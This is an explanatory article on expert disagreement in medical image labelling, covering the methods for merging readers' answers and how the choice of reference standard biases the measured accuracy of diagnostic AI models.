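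Chest X-ray datasets have a similar problem. Abdalla and Fine compared the categories of CheXpert with those of ChestX-ray14, another large public collection, and of a commercial product. ChestX-ray14 has separate categories for a nodule and a mass, while CheXpert puts both under "lung lesion". Someone who combines the two collections has to decide how to match the categories, and a poor match creates errors that no radiologist made. Readers may also name the same finding differently because of their experience, preferred terms and place of training, or because of how common a disease is locally, according to *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*. Written instructions can reduce these differences, as a later section explains.

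Annotation styles differ between hospitals and datasets. *Rethinking Generalization* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two hospitals that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI. One wants to count lesions, so its annotators mark many small ones. The other wants to track total lesion volume and ends up with fewer, larger outlines. Both sets of outlines suit their purpose. The lesions also fade into healthy tissue and may adjoin an area of slightly abnormal white matter that has no accepted definition, so every annotator has to choose where to draw the edge.

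Experts sometimes disagree because one of them makes a slip. Fractures were the clearest example in the study by Duggan and colleagues. Individual readers missed a broken second rib but quickly accepted it when another reader pointed it out. In one of the two groups, every disputed fracture was marked present after discussion. A reader might also click the wrong box or lose concentration at the end of a long session.

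### Why only slips are noise

Engineers often call all of this disagreement "label noise". Noise usually means random error around a true value, which collecting more measurements reduces. Slips roughly fit this description, because a reader who overlooks a rib fracture today would probably see it tomorrow, and another reader may see it now.

Averaging repeated outlines by the same annotator reduces random error but not consistent error. Suppose an annotator habitually draws an edge a fixed distance b from its true position, with an additional random error of typical size s. The average of n outlines is then off by b plus a random error of about s/√n. If b and s are both 1 mm, averaging 25 outlines reduces the random error to about 0.2 mm but leaves the habitual error at 1 mm. Nichyporuk and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liao and colleagues, which found that random annotation errors are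 easier to deal with than consistent ones.

It also isn't clear that b is an error. Calling it one requires knowing the true edge, and two hospitals with different aims may each draw the edge in a defensible place. A radiologist with a low threshold for reporting fluid isn't making a mistake each time a colleague with a high threshold disagrees. When the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, averaging many opinions gives a good estimate of how expert opinion is split, but it doesn't show whether the patient has the disease.

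When a pathologist wavers over diagnosing atypia, the variation is partly random. Repeated readings would give a steadier answer, but that answer would reflect the pathologist's own threshold, which might still differ from a colleague's.

### How a model loses score on another style

Nichyporuk and colleagues tested the effect of annotation style with scans from six clinical trials of multiple sclerosis. They used 390 patients from each trial, with 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The scans in each trial came from about 80 scanners, but the team processed them all the same way, so differences between the images were small. A company's software drafted the outlines used as labels, and trained experts corrected them. The trials ran at different times, and the software had probably changed between them.

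The team trained one model on each trial and another on all six. The Dice scores below are for two of the trials, one of patients with relapsing disease and one of patients whose disease had worsened steadily from the start.

| Training data | Tested on the relapsing trial | Tested on the progressive trial |
|---|---|---|
| Relapsing trial only | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| Progressive trial only | 0.669 | 0.742 |
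| All six trials pooled | 0.766 | 0.738 |
| All six trials, with each scan's trial identified | 0.787 | 0.744 |

Each single-trial model scored about 0.1 lower on the other trial. The pooled model was trained on six times as many patients but scored slightly below the model trained on the matching trial. It had to produce one outline for each scan without knowing which style the reference would follow, and a compromise between two styles matches neither well.

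The last row comes from a model that knew which trial each scan belonged to. All trials shared most of the network's weights, but at many points inside the network the software standardised the signal z and then rescaled it with two numbers specific to trial s:

output = γₛ × (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + βₛ

Changing the style setting s makes the same network outline the same scan in another trial's style. When the team gave it scans from the relapsing trial but set s to the progressive trial, Dice fell from 0.787 to 0.694. The scans and shared weights hadn't changed, so the drop came from s. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the gap comes mostly from differences in labels rather than in patients or scanners.

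Trials with similar values of γ and β had similar labelling styles. The two relapsing trials matched one trial of secondary progressive disease, in which steady worsening follows a relapsing phase. The other secondary progressive trial matched a trial of disease that was progressive from the start. The groups therefore followed the version of the labelling process rather than the type of disease. When the team pooled only the first group of three trials, Dice rose to between 0.792 and 0.794, above the single-trial models, so more data helped when the labels followed the same convention.

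Each scan in the study had only one label, so the team couldn't compare two human styles on the same patient. The styles also came largely from the drafting software, and differences between hospitals whose doctors draw by hand may be less regular and harder for a model to learn. Still, a hospital that tests a purchased model against its own outlines can see a drop in Dice even if the model finds every lesion, especially when the lesions are small. The hospital should look at the outlines before deciding that the model has failed.

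### Why published figures are hard to compare

Di Grezia and colleagues reported a lower kappa for enhancement (0.54) than for density (0.68). If the readers' own grades were distributed like the final consensus grades, about half of this gap comes from how common each grade was, rather than from enhancement being harder to grade. The consensus put 55% of the women in the lowest enhancement grade, while the density grades were more evenly spread, so chance agreement was about 0.41 for enhancement and 0.29 for density. The kappas then imply that two readers gave the same grade about 73% of the time for enhancement and 77% for density.

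Agreement also depends on which cases researchers choose. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists from the UK and Ireland reviewed ten biopsies that local groups had already failed to agree on, so low agreement on this set would be weak evidence about everyday work. By contrast, *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* mentions a routine review before surgery that found discrepancies in 403 of 4,950 breast biopsies, or about 8%. Duggan and colleagues added abnormal X-rays to their set and dropped 11 images that most readers in one group considered poor. Adding abnormal cases makes rare findings easier to study, but removing poor images makes agreement look better than it would be in everyday work.

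Agreement also depends on when it is measured. Two mammography studies report a kappa of 0.82, but neither figure reflects unaided expert agreement. Di Grezia and colleagues measured 0.82 after the five radiologists received AI support, up from the 0.54 and 0.68 they reached alone. Readers who see the same suggestion tend to converge on it whether or not it is right.

The other 0.82 comes from *MammoExpert* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,379 mammograms from Google Images, PubMed and other open sources. Nine senior radiologists annotated them, and each had cases that nobody else received. A two-person team then checked the annotations and discussed disputed cases with the original annotator. The paper reports 0.82 as the agreement among "the three radiologists" but doesn't specify which three, or whether they answered before or after the discussion. Published teaching images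 are probably also clearer than the average screening mammogram. The figure may be accurate for whatever it measured, but it can't be compared with the 0.54 and 0.68.

*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites work by Yang and colleagues showing that conclusions about the quality of annotated outlines depend on which agreement measure researchers choose. Duggan and colleagues similarly note that their readers gave the same answer on more than 70% of images even for findings with an alpha of about 0.3.

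Many studies publish no agreement figure. Of the 44 studies of AI for root-tip disease that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, 17 gave a figure for their own reference labels. Another 17 did not mention agreement, seven described reaching a consensus without measuring how much the readers had disagreed, and three gave a figure for something other than their own labels. In cervical cytology, the study of cells from the cervix, Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, found a figure for only four of 28 datasets (14.3%) published between 2005 and 2025. Guo and colleagues also note that agreement figures are often missing in thyroid ultrasound. Where dental studies did report agreement, the kappa was as low as 0.27, so readers can't be assumed to have agreed when a study gives no figure.

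## How several expert opinions become one label

Most training software and scoring methods require one label per image, so when several experts have read the same image, someone has to reduce their answers to one label. The method affects the cost of the dataset, the labels themselves and sometimes which model scores best.

### One reader or a vote

Having one expert read each image is the cheapest method, but then nobody can tell which labels are doubtful. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), an expert panel disagreed with the local pathologist's diagnosis in 14.9% of cases.

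In a majority vote, several experts, usually three or five, read the image independently, and the most common answer becomes the label. If each of three readers detects a disease with probability p and their errors are independent, at least two of them detect it with probability p²(3 − 2p). This is 0.90 for p = 0.8 but only 0.35 for p = 0.4. Voting therefore improves on a single reader when readers are usually right, but does worse for a subtle lesion that most readers miss.

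For yes-or-no findings, a team can get the same labels as a three-reader majority vote with fewer readings, as long as the third reader doesn't know the first two readers' answers. If the first two agree, a third can't change the result, so only the disputed images need a third reading. Sultan and colleagues sent 4.74% of their X-rays to a third radiologist, which comes to about 2.05 readings per image instead of three.

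Voting also removes the margin, so in a finished dataset a label that won by one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. The melanoma panel agreed completely on 424 of 792 cases, and at least five pathologists agreed on 720. Early disease was the hardest, with complete agreement on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas.

### Discussion until the readers agree

In adjudication by discussion, specialists first read the images independently, as they would for a vote, then review the disputed ones together until they agree. This is the most expensive method because several specialists have to spend time on the same difficult images.

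In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017, journal publication 2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues measured what discussion adds to independent grading. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, in five steps from none to proliferative. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then discussed those they disagreed on. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately. The table compares each set of first grades with the specialists' final consensus. Sensitivity and specificity are for moderate or worse disease.

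| First grades | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% | 0.82 |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% | 0.80 |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% | 0.91 |
| Vote of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Vote of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |

The specialists' vote missed 25 of the 210 images that the consensus graded moderate or worse, classing 22 of those 25 as healthy. Discussion changed the vote's grade for 113 images, raising it in 97. A specialist also reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus. The most common causes of these differences were missed microaneurysms (36%), which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and artefacts such as dust on the lens (20%). Discussion lets a reader who spots a microaneurysm point it out to two colleagues who overlooked it and would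 otherwise outvote that reader.

The three specialists discussed only the images they disagreed on, so if all three missed disease in an eye, the reference standard recorded that eye as healthy and the table can't show the error. The vote caught 88.1% of the diseased images, close to the 87% or so expected if the specialists' errors had been independent. This match is weak evidence of independence, because their own consensus decided which images counted as diseased.

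The choice of standard also changed how much the models seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A 2016 model scored 0.952 against the specialists' vote and 0.942 against the consensus, while their improved model scored 0.986 against both. To limit the cost, they adjudicated only 3,737 development images, or 0.22% of the total, and used them to choose between model settings. They also enlarged the training set, changed the network and raised the image resolution, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adjudication.

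A senior or confident colleague can win a discussion without being right, and the consensus grade doesn't show whether this happened. Specialist C's first grades came closest to the final consensus. C may have seen more than A and B or been more persuasive, and the figures fit both explanations because the consensus is the only standard for comparison. Some teams let the most senior reader decide every dispute. If that reader is wrong, a junior reader's correct answer counts as an error. Evidence can also settle a discussion, as when one of Duggan and colleagues' radiologists persuaded a panel by measuring the heart. Saving each reader's first grade at least lets a team check afterwards whether the same person always prevailed.

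A panel's agreement depends partly on rules it sets for itself. Krause and colleagues' specialists found the official grades unclear on points such as how many haemorrhages make a case severe. Many of their disputes ended once they agreed on tighter definitions, but another panel might choose different ones. Discussion also can't add information to an unclear image, which is probably why Duggan and colleagues' two panels reached opposite conclusions about the same lung. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish this inherent uncertainty from the uncertainty that comes from the labelling process. More readers, better training and better tools can reduce only the second kind.

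### Weighting readers by their accuracy

A vote gives every reader equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that takes account of how often each reader errs. The input is a table of who gave which answer to which image. The output is a probability for each possible label, together with error rates for each reader. The rule is

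P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × θ₃ₖ × …

where πₖ is the prevalence of label k, and θ₁ₖ is the probability that reader 1 would give the answer they actually gave if the true label were k. The other readers' terms work the same way. Dividing each result by the sum over all possible labels turns it into a probability.

Suppose a reader with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity says "positive", while two readers with 60% sensitivity and 70% specificity say "negative". At 50% prevalence, the two products are

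positive: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0760

negative: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0123

so the label is positive with probability 0.86, although the vote was two to one against. At 5% prevalence, the products are 0.0076 and 0.0233, and the probability falls to 0.25. The more probable label switches at a prevalence of about 14%. The same three readings can therefore deserve one label in a screening collection and another in a collection that a team has enriched with abnormal cases.

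Nobody knows the readers' error rates in advance, because measuring them directly would require the true labels. Dawid and Skene's method estimates the error rates and the true labels together. It starts with rough labels, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each reader departs from them. It then uses these error rates in the rule above to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

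This can work because the pattern of agreement between readers depends on their accuracy. Suppose three readers err independently, and each is as accurate on positive images as on negative ones. If g is the share of images on which readers i and j agree, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their accuracies, then

2g − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

If reader 1 agrees with each of readers 2 and 3 on 63.5% of images, and readers 2 and 3 agree with each other on 54.5%, the three equations give an accuracy of 95% for reader 1 and 65% for each of the others. The equations also have a second solution, with accuracies of 5% and 35%, so the software must assume that readers do better than chance. With only two readers, there would be one equation for two unknowns.

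Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the original estimation method often produces error rates of exactly zero. If a reader's estimated false-positive rate were zero, their "positive" would override any number of colleagues, because a single zero makes the whole product for "negative" zero. The paper's software instead starts with a weak assumption about every reader, equivalent to roughly eight imaginary earlier readings of which 60% were right. If the true labels were known, a reader who got ten out of ten right would then have an estimated accuracy of 0.82 instead of 1. The readers don't all have to see every image, but they need enough images in common for the software to compare them.

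### Readers who make the same mistakes

Multiplying the readers' probabilities is valid only if, for a given true label, the readers make errors independently. This may not hold when readers trained together and share habits, or when a blurred or ambiguous image misleads all of them. Stutz and colleagues also assume independence in their model and call it a simplification.

Suppose readers 2 and 3 in the last example share a habit. Each is still right on 65% of images, but both are right on 55% and both wrong on 25%, so they now agree on 80%. Reader 1 is unchanged. The same equations now give accuracies of 67% for reader 1 and 89% for readers 2 and 3, because they treat agreement caused by the shared habit as evidence of skill. If reader 1 says "positive" and the other two say "negative", at 50% prevalence the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.03, when the correct figure is 0.90.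 The wrong accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so the error can't be detected from the readings. A majority vote would also get this image wrong, but it wouldn't attach a confident probability to the error.

### STAPLE: the same idea for outlines

Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, applied this approach to outlines. STAPLE takes several outlines of the same structure, drawn by people or software, and treats each voxel as either inside or outside the structure. It estimates the probability that each voxel is inside, along with the performance of each person or program. It can also account for where the structure usually lies and for the fact that neighbouring voxels tend to belong together. *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation*, a recommendation from European radiology and cancer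 research organisations, describes STAPLE as widely used and advises combining as many manual outlines as possible.

To turn the probabilities into an outline, the user has to pick a cutoff. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* fused the experts' and non-experts' outlines separately and used the software's default cutoff of 0.95.

Most of a scan is background that no reader marks, so every reader's estimated specificity is close to 1. Suppose five readers each have 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and the structure fills 1% of the scan. Each reader who marks a voxel multiplies the odds that it belongs to the structure by 900, while each one who leaves it out divides them by about ten. If two readers mark the voxel and three don't, the probability that it belongs to the structure is 0.89. The voxel is therefore included in the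 label at a cutoff of 0.5, even though most readers left it out, but not at a cutoff of 0.95.

In *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (2014), Van Leemput and Sabuncu showed that STAPLE's weighting can in practice amount to a vote with an unusually low threshold. With five outlines, the original version of STAPLE gave almost exactly the same result as keeping every voxel that at least two outlines included. With 37 outlines, a voxel needed to be in only about one in seven, so the fused structure grew towards the area covered by any outline at all.

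Leaving out the voxels on which all outlines agree avoids the low threshold but makes the estimates less stable. When Van Leemput and Sabuncu did this with five outlines, the algorithm failed to find the best-scoring solution in 55% of cases. Adding the assumption that readers perform better than chance helped, but in 23% of cases a different starting point still led to a better-scoring solution. Software had transferred the outlines from other people's brain scans, so the percentages may differ for clinicians' drawings. But few clinical datasets have more than five outlines per scan, and the results were least stable with so few.

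### Keeping the disagreement

The methods so far produce one answer, or a probability that one answer is correct. A soft label records how the experts split. If two of five experts mark a voxel, its label is 0.4, and the model learns to predict 0.4 there. Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation*, note that soft labels reduce a model's overconfidence near uncertain edges. Soft labels need no more readings than a vote, but a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the share of all such experts who would mark a voxel. For two out of five, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 77%.

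A single label can leave out a dangerous condition that most of the experts listed, as a dermatology study by Stutz and colleagues shows. Dermatologists looked at photographs and ranked the conditions they thought possible from a list of 419. For one patient, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. The standard way to merge such lists gives one point to a first choice, half a point to a second choice and a third of a point to a third choice. If conditions tied for a place score equally, haemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma 3.33, so the label is haemangioma.

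Stutz and colleagues compared two models on this case. Both listed haemangioma among their top three suggestions, so both would be correct by that label, but only one also listed melanoma. The researchers instead generated many plausible versions of the panel's combined opinion, and melanoma came first in some of them. The model that listed melanoma included the leading condition in every version, while the other included it in 70%.

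The leading condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases, and a model's accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable versions. The models' ranking changed when their second and third suggestions were also scored. The variation depends on how much the user trusts the dermatologists, a setting that Stutz and colleagues vary rather than estimate. Two other dermatologists who reviewed especially uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and little of it to mistakes.

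*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may score no better than a random labeller when the reference labels are uncertain enough. Suppose experts would split 60–40 on an image, and a majority vote of three of them sets the label. A fourth expert would match that label 53% of the time, while a coin flip would match it 50% of the time. With a 90–10 split, the fourth expert would match it 88% of the time. A test full of disputed images can therefore give a skilled reader and a poor model similar scores.

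Voted labels also cause problems for systems that list possible diagnoses, with each list made long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Stutz and co-authors used voted labels to set this rate at 72% for skin conditions (*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, 2023). Measured against the experts' own annotations, the lists fell short of that rate by 10% on average.

### Models that predict the spread of opinion

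Some segmentation models produce many plausible outlines for one scan instead of a single average. The Probabilistic U-Net, an early example, draws a random code each time and turns it into an outline. Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues train such a model with a penalty that falls when the model's outlines resemble the experts' and when the model's outlines vary. This discourages the model from repeating one compromise outline that no expert drew.

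Other models learn each annotator's style. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process*, used 6,644 ultrasound images of the prostate. Three researchers outlined each image, and a clinician refined their majority vote into a reference. The model gives each pixel a reference score τ with uncertainty η², and each annotator a a bias μₐ and a variance σₐ². The probability that annotator a marks the pixel is

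Φ((τ + μₐ) / √(1 + η² + σₐ²))

where Φ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 giving 0.5. The learned biases were 0.27, −1.04 and 0.77. For a pixel exactly on the reference edge (τ = 0, ignoring η), these biases and the learned variances give probabilities of 60%, 23% and 72%. The second annotator draws the prostate smaller than the other two.

The model overlapped with the clinician's reference about as well as a separate network trained on that reference alone (Dice 0.843 against 0.840). Its calibration error was slightly lower (0.025 against 0.029), meaning its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. When Li and colleagues changed the settings by hand, bias harmed calibration much more than variance did. For a team with a fixed budget, this is a reason to agree on a drawing convention before paying for repeat outlines. But a single bias per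 person can't describe someone who draws too wide at one end of the gland and too narrow at the other. The annotators also weren't clinicians, and the reference was based on their own vote, so the biases show how each person departed from a reference they had helped to shape.

*TwinTrack* (Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues, 2026) predicts the share of experts who would mark each voxel as pancreatic cancer on CT, where the tumour's edge is often unclear. One network finds the pancreas, and the average of three others gives each voxel a tumour score. The team then adjusted these scores using 40 scans, each outlined by five experts. They grouped the voxels by score and fitted a curve that maps each group's average score to the average share of experts who marked its voxels as cancer. The curve never falls as the score rises, so the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order. Only a small set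 of scans needs outlines from several experts, and the networks don't have to be retrained.

On 64 test scans, the adjustment raised soft Dice, a version of Dice designed for soft labels, from 0.553 to 0.569 and lowered the calibration error from 0.0156 to 0.0147. These gains are small, although the calibration error understates the improvement near the tumour because easy background voxels dominate it. Adjusting the scores to match only one expert's outlines lowered soft Dice to 0.300. Fitting a curve to each expert separately and averaging the results gave a soft Dice of 0.307. The paper's algebra suggests that this average should come close to the curve for the whole panel, so some other detail of the fitting may explain part of the gap.

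### What "40% of experts would mark this" means

If the model is well calibrated, the voxels to which it gives 40% were marked, on average, by about 40% of experts. Unlike an ordinary outline, this figure shows a clinician that colleagues would probably disagree about this part of the edge, which is a good reason to look again or ask for a second opinion.

When a model is calibrated to expert labels, a value of 40% means that about 40% of experts would mark the tissue as tumour, not that the tissue has a 40% chance of being cancer. If experts routinely overlook a thin extension of tumour along a blood vessel, a perfectly calibrated model will give that extension a value near 0%. Finding out what is there takes evidence from outside the image, such as a tissue sample.

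The figure doesn't explain why the experts disagree either. TwinTrack's adjustment uses only the average of their marks, so it can't distinguish a panel in which two of five experts always draw large outlines from one in which all five are unsure. The average also comes from a particular panel and set of scans, so it may be wrong for an individual patient or for a hospital whose doctors draw differently.

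The number also doesn't determine whether to treat the area. A radiotherapist might include a region at 40% because missing tumour seems worse than irradiating a few millimetres of healthy tissue, but leave out a region with the same value next to the bowel, where the radiation could do more harm.

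## When expert opinion is the wrong standard

Every way of merging readers' answers produces some version of the panel's opinion, but patients need to know things such as whether they have the disease or what will happen if it goes untreated. A panel can be unanimous about an image and still be wrong about the patient, either because the disease leaves no visible trace or because all the readers learned the same unreliable sign. Adding more readers with the same training won't expose either mistake.

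Papilloedema shows why an expert's reading of an image can be the wrong standard. It is a swelling of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, caused by raised pressure inside the skull. The pressure may come from a brain tumour or a bleed and can be fatal. A photograph of the retina shows the swelling but not its cause, and harmless deposits in the nerve can look much the same. Doctors can measure the pressure of the fluid by lumbar puncture, using a needle inserted into the lower back.

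*Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* (Rambabu, Edmiston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 deep learning systems for this task. Eye specialists or other expert clinicians set the reference standard for twelve of them, or thirteen counting one for which the review's table lists neuro-ophthalmologists. Only one study used direct evidence of raised pressure, either a brain scan showing the cause or a lumbar puncture reading above 28 cm of water. Three didn't report where their labels came from, and two described the source vaguely.

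These counts don't show how many labels were wrong. For BONSAI, the best documented of the systems, neuro-ophthalmologists supplied full clinical diagnoses, which can draw on much more than the photograph. Other labels may rest on the photograph alone, and the count of twelve includes both kinds.

Expert opinion is the usual standard largely because it comes with the image. According to slides published by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, every hospital's archive holds knee X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but knee X-rays paired with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find.

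### The scoring ceiling

Suppose every image has a yes-or-no answer. The reference standard is right with probability r, the model is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The model scores a point when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match:

measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With r = 0.90, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%, so it appears to make 14 errors per 100 images when it made five. The formula rearranges to (1 − r) + a(2r − 1), so the measured gap between any two models is the real gap multiplied by 2r − 1. At r = 0.75, a real difference of ten points in accuracy appears as five.

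*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) points out that researchers who treat the reference as perfect cannot find that a new test is better than it.

When a disease is rare, errors in the reference standard can lower a model's measured sensitivity far more than its measured accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the reference detects 45 of them but also labels 19 healthy patients as ill. The reference is right for 97.6% of patients, so a perfect model would have a measured accuracy of 97.6%. Its measured sensitivity would be only 70%, because it would flag 45 of the 64 patients whom the reference labels as ill.

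### Errors in common

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the model's errors are independent of the panel's. A model trained on a panel's labels learns the panel's consistent mistakes, and if the same panel also labels the test images, those mistakes are scored as correct. If the panel is right 90% of the time, a model that copied all its answers would score 100% but also be right only 90% of the time.

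For the general case, let e be the model's true error rate, f the reference's error rate, and x the share of images on which both are wrong. Then

measured accuracy = 1 − e − f + 2x

Independence means x = ef. The lowest possible score comes when the errors never coincide, and the highest when they overlap as much as they can. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) uses the same best and worst cases to bound sensitivity and specificity when a language model supplies the labels. With a reference that is right 90% of the time, the limits are:

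| True accuracy of the model | Lowest score | Score if errors are independent | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 74% | 90% |

A model that is wrong on one image in five can thus score as well as a perfect one. If a model scores 86% against this reference, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 76%, far worse than the panel's, to 96%, clearly better. Knowing the panel's error rate doesn't narrow this range unless the researchers also know how often the model and the panel are wrong on the same images.

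### Claims to match or beat experts

Suppose the model that copies its panel is compared with outside radiologists who are right 92% of the time and err independently of the panel. Against the panel's labels, the model scores 100% and the radiologists score 84%. A paper could report that the model beat the radiologists by 16 points, although the radiologists are more accurate. The bias can also favor radiologists. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and shares half the panel's errors scores 90%, while a model that is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the panel scores 86%.

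Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same readers against two expert standards. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, they note that a reader who spots disease missed by both the model and the labels is penalized for it.

Published comparisons of AI with radiologists often use the opinion of other radiologists as the reference standard. Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, tested a commercial system on 229 CT scans of the chest and abdomen, looking for 16 findings. Its AUC was 0.88, against 0.78 to 0.81 for four radiologists. (The AUC measures how well a test separates positive from negative cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The reference was the consensus of two more senior radiologists, who had no biopsies or follow-up to consult. Against that consensus, the system missed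 161 findings and raised 262 false alarms, while each of the four radiologists missed 470 to 562 and raised at most 27.

The four may have overlooked a lot, or the two senior colleagues may have recorded small abnormalities that the others thought not worth mentioning. The distinction hardly matters for some of the 16 findings, such as whether an aorta is at least 40 mm wide, because a careful reader can measure that on the scan. Determining whether a liver lesion or an enlarged lymph node is cancer usually requires a tissue sample or follow-up over time, so for those findings the study measures only agreement with the two senior colleagues.

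Rambabu and colleagues report a similar result in children. A model detected 87.8% of mild papilloedema, while two human experts detected 53.1% and 49%. The reference was a neuro-ophthalmologist's classification. The model's lead is impressive if that classification drew on the children's scans and lumbar punctures, but if it came from the photographs alone, the model may mostly have learned that specialist's way of reading them.

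A study with only expert labels can still make a sound claim about agreement. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimated how often a program that finds cell nuclei on breast cancer slides would match a future qualified reader, without treating any reader's answer as the truth. Raw agreement with five readers was about 55% over 1,144 locations. The estimates ranged from 41% to 65% under different assumptions about how the readers and the program depend on each other and on the slides. All the slides came from five patients, so another set could give a different figure.

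### Tissue, follow-up, surgery and laboratory tests

Biopsy is the most common alternative to expert opinion. A pathologist examining a piece of the tumour has evidence that the radiologist lacked. But doctors seldom take tissue from people whose scans look normal, so the radiologist's opinion still influences who gets a biopsy.

Suppose 1,000 men have a prostate scan and 50 have cancer. Radiologists flag 100 men, 40 of them with cancer, and only those 100 have a biopsy. If a study includes only the biopsied men, the radiologists appear to have missed no cancers. If it includes everyone and counts the unbiopsied men as healthy, and a model finds the other ten cancers, the study counts those ten findings as false alarms.

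A biopsy needle can miss the tumour, and Elmore's study of breast biopsies showed that pathologists disagree about diagnoses. For a model that reads pathology slides, the pathologist's diagnosis is itself an expert's opinion of the image.

Follow-up can provide some of the missing evidence. If a man whose scan looked normal is still free of cancer several years later, the reading was probably correct. But some patients move away or change hospital, and a cancer diagnosed elsewhere may never reach the study's records. A cancer that appears after three years may also have been absent on the day of the scan, so the team has to choose a partly arbitrary time cut-off.

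Laboratory measurements are more objective, but they may capture something the image doesn't show. Rambabu and colleagues note that the optic disc can look normal despite high pressure in the skull, for instance soon after a head injury. A model trained on lumbar puncture readings would have to find raised pressure in photographs that contain no sign of it. Its errors on those patients would reflect the limits of the photograph, and a panel's labels would hide those limits.

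Surgery is easy to find in hospital records, but whether a patient has it depends on a decision as well as the disease. The 2022 review *Artificial intelligence in diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis and prediction of arthroplasty outcomes* notes that the threshold for booking a knee replacement can vary with a hospital's resources and policy. The most informative cases can also be very scarce. In 2020, *Deep Learning Predicts Total Knee Replacement from Magnetic Resonance Images* used data on 4,796 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. Only 66 cases had a knee replacement within five years despite no sign of arthritis on X-ray. The test set included 12 of these, so one more correct prediction among them would raise sensitivity for this group by about eight percentage points.

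Tissue labels still allow comparisons that expert opinion can't. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports on PI-CAI-2B, a system trained on 18,471 prostate MRI scans and tested on three other groups of men. Its AUC for detecting cancer of Gleason grade group 2 or higher, which pathologists grade from tissue, was between 0.84 and 0.89.

Results at a fixed threshold differed between the two screening groups. In one group of 1,108 men, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the other, with 390 men, it found a similar number of significant cancers with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. If the radiologists' opinion had been the standard, the extra cancers in the first group would have counted as false alarms, along with the unnecessary biopsies. The developers concluded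 that the system was comparable to standard radiology. However, the threshold results cover only a subset of men with tissue confirmation, so the choice of whom to biopsy may still have influenced them.

### Training on the patient's pain

The best-known case for replacing the expert's label is knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade it from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, mainly by looking for bony growths and narrowing of the joint space. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that factors outside the knee, such as stress, make the pain worse. Another is that the scale, which was developed in the 1950s in a white British population, misses a source of pain in the knee.

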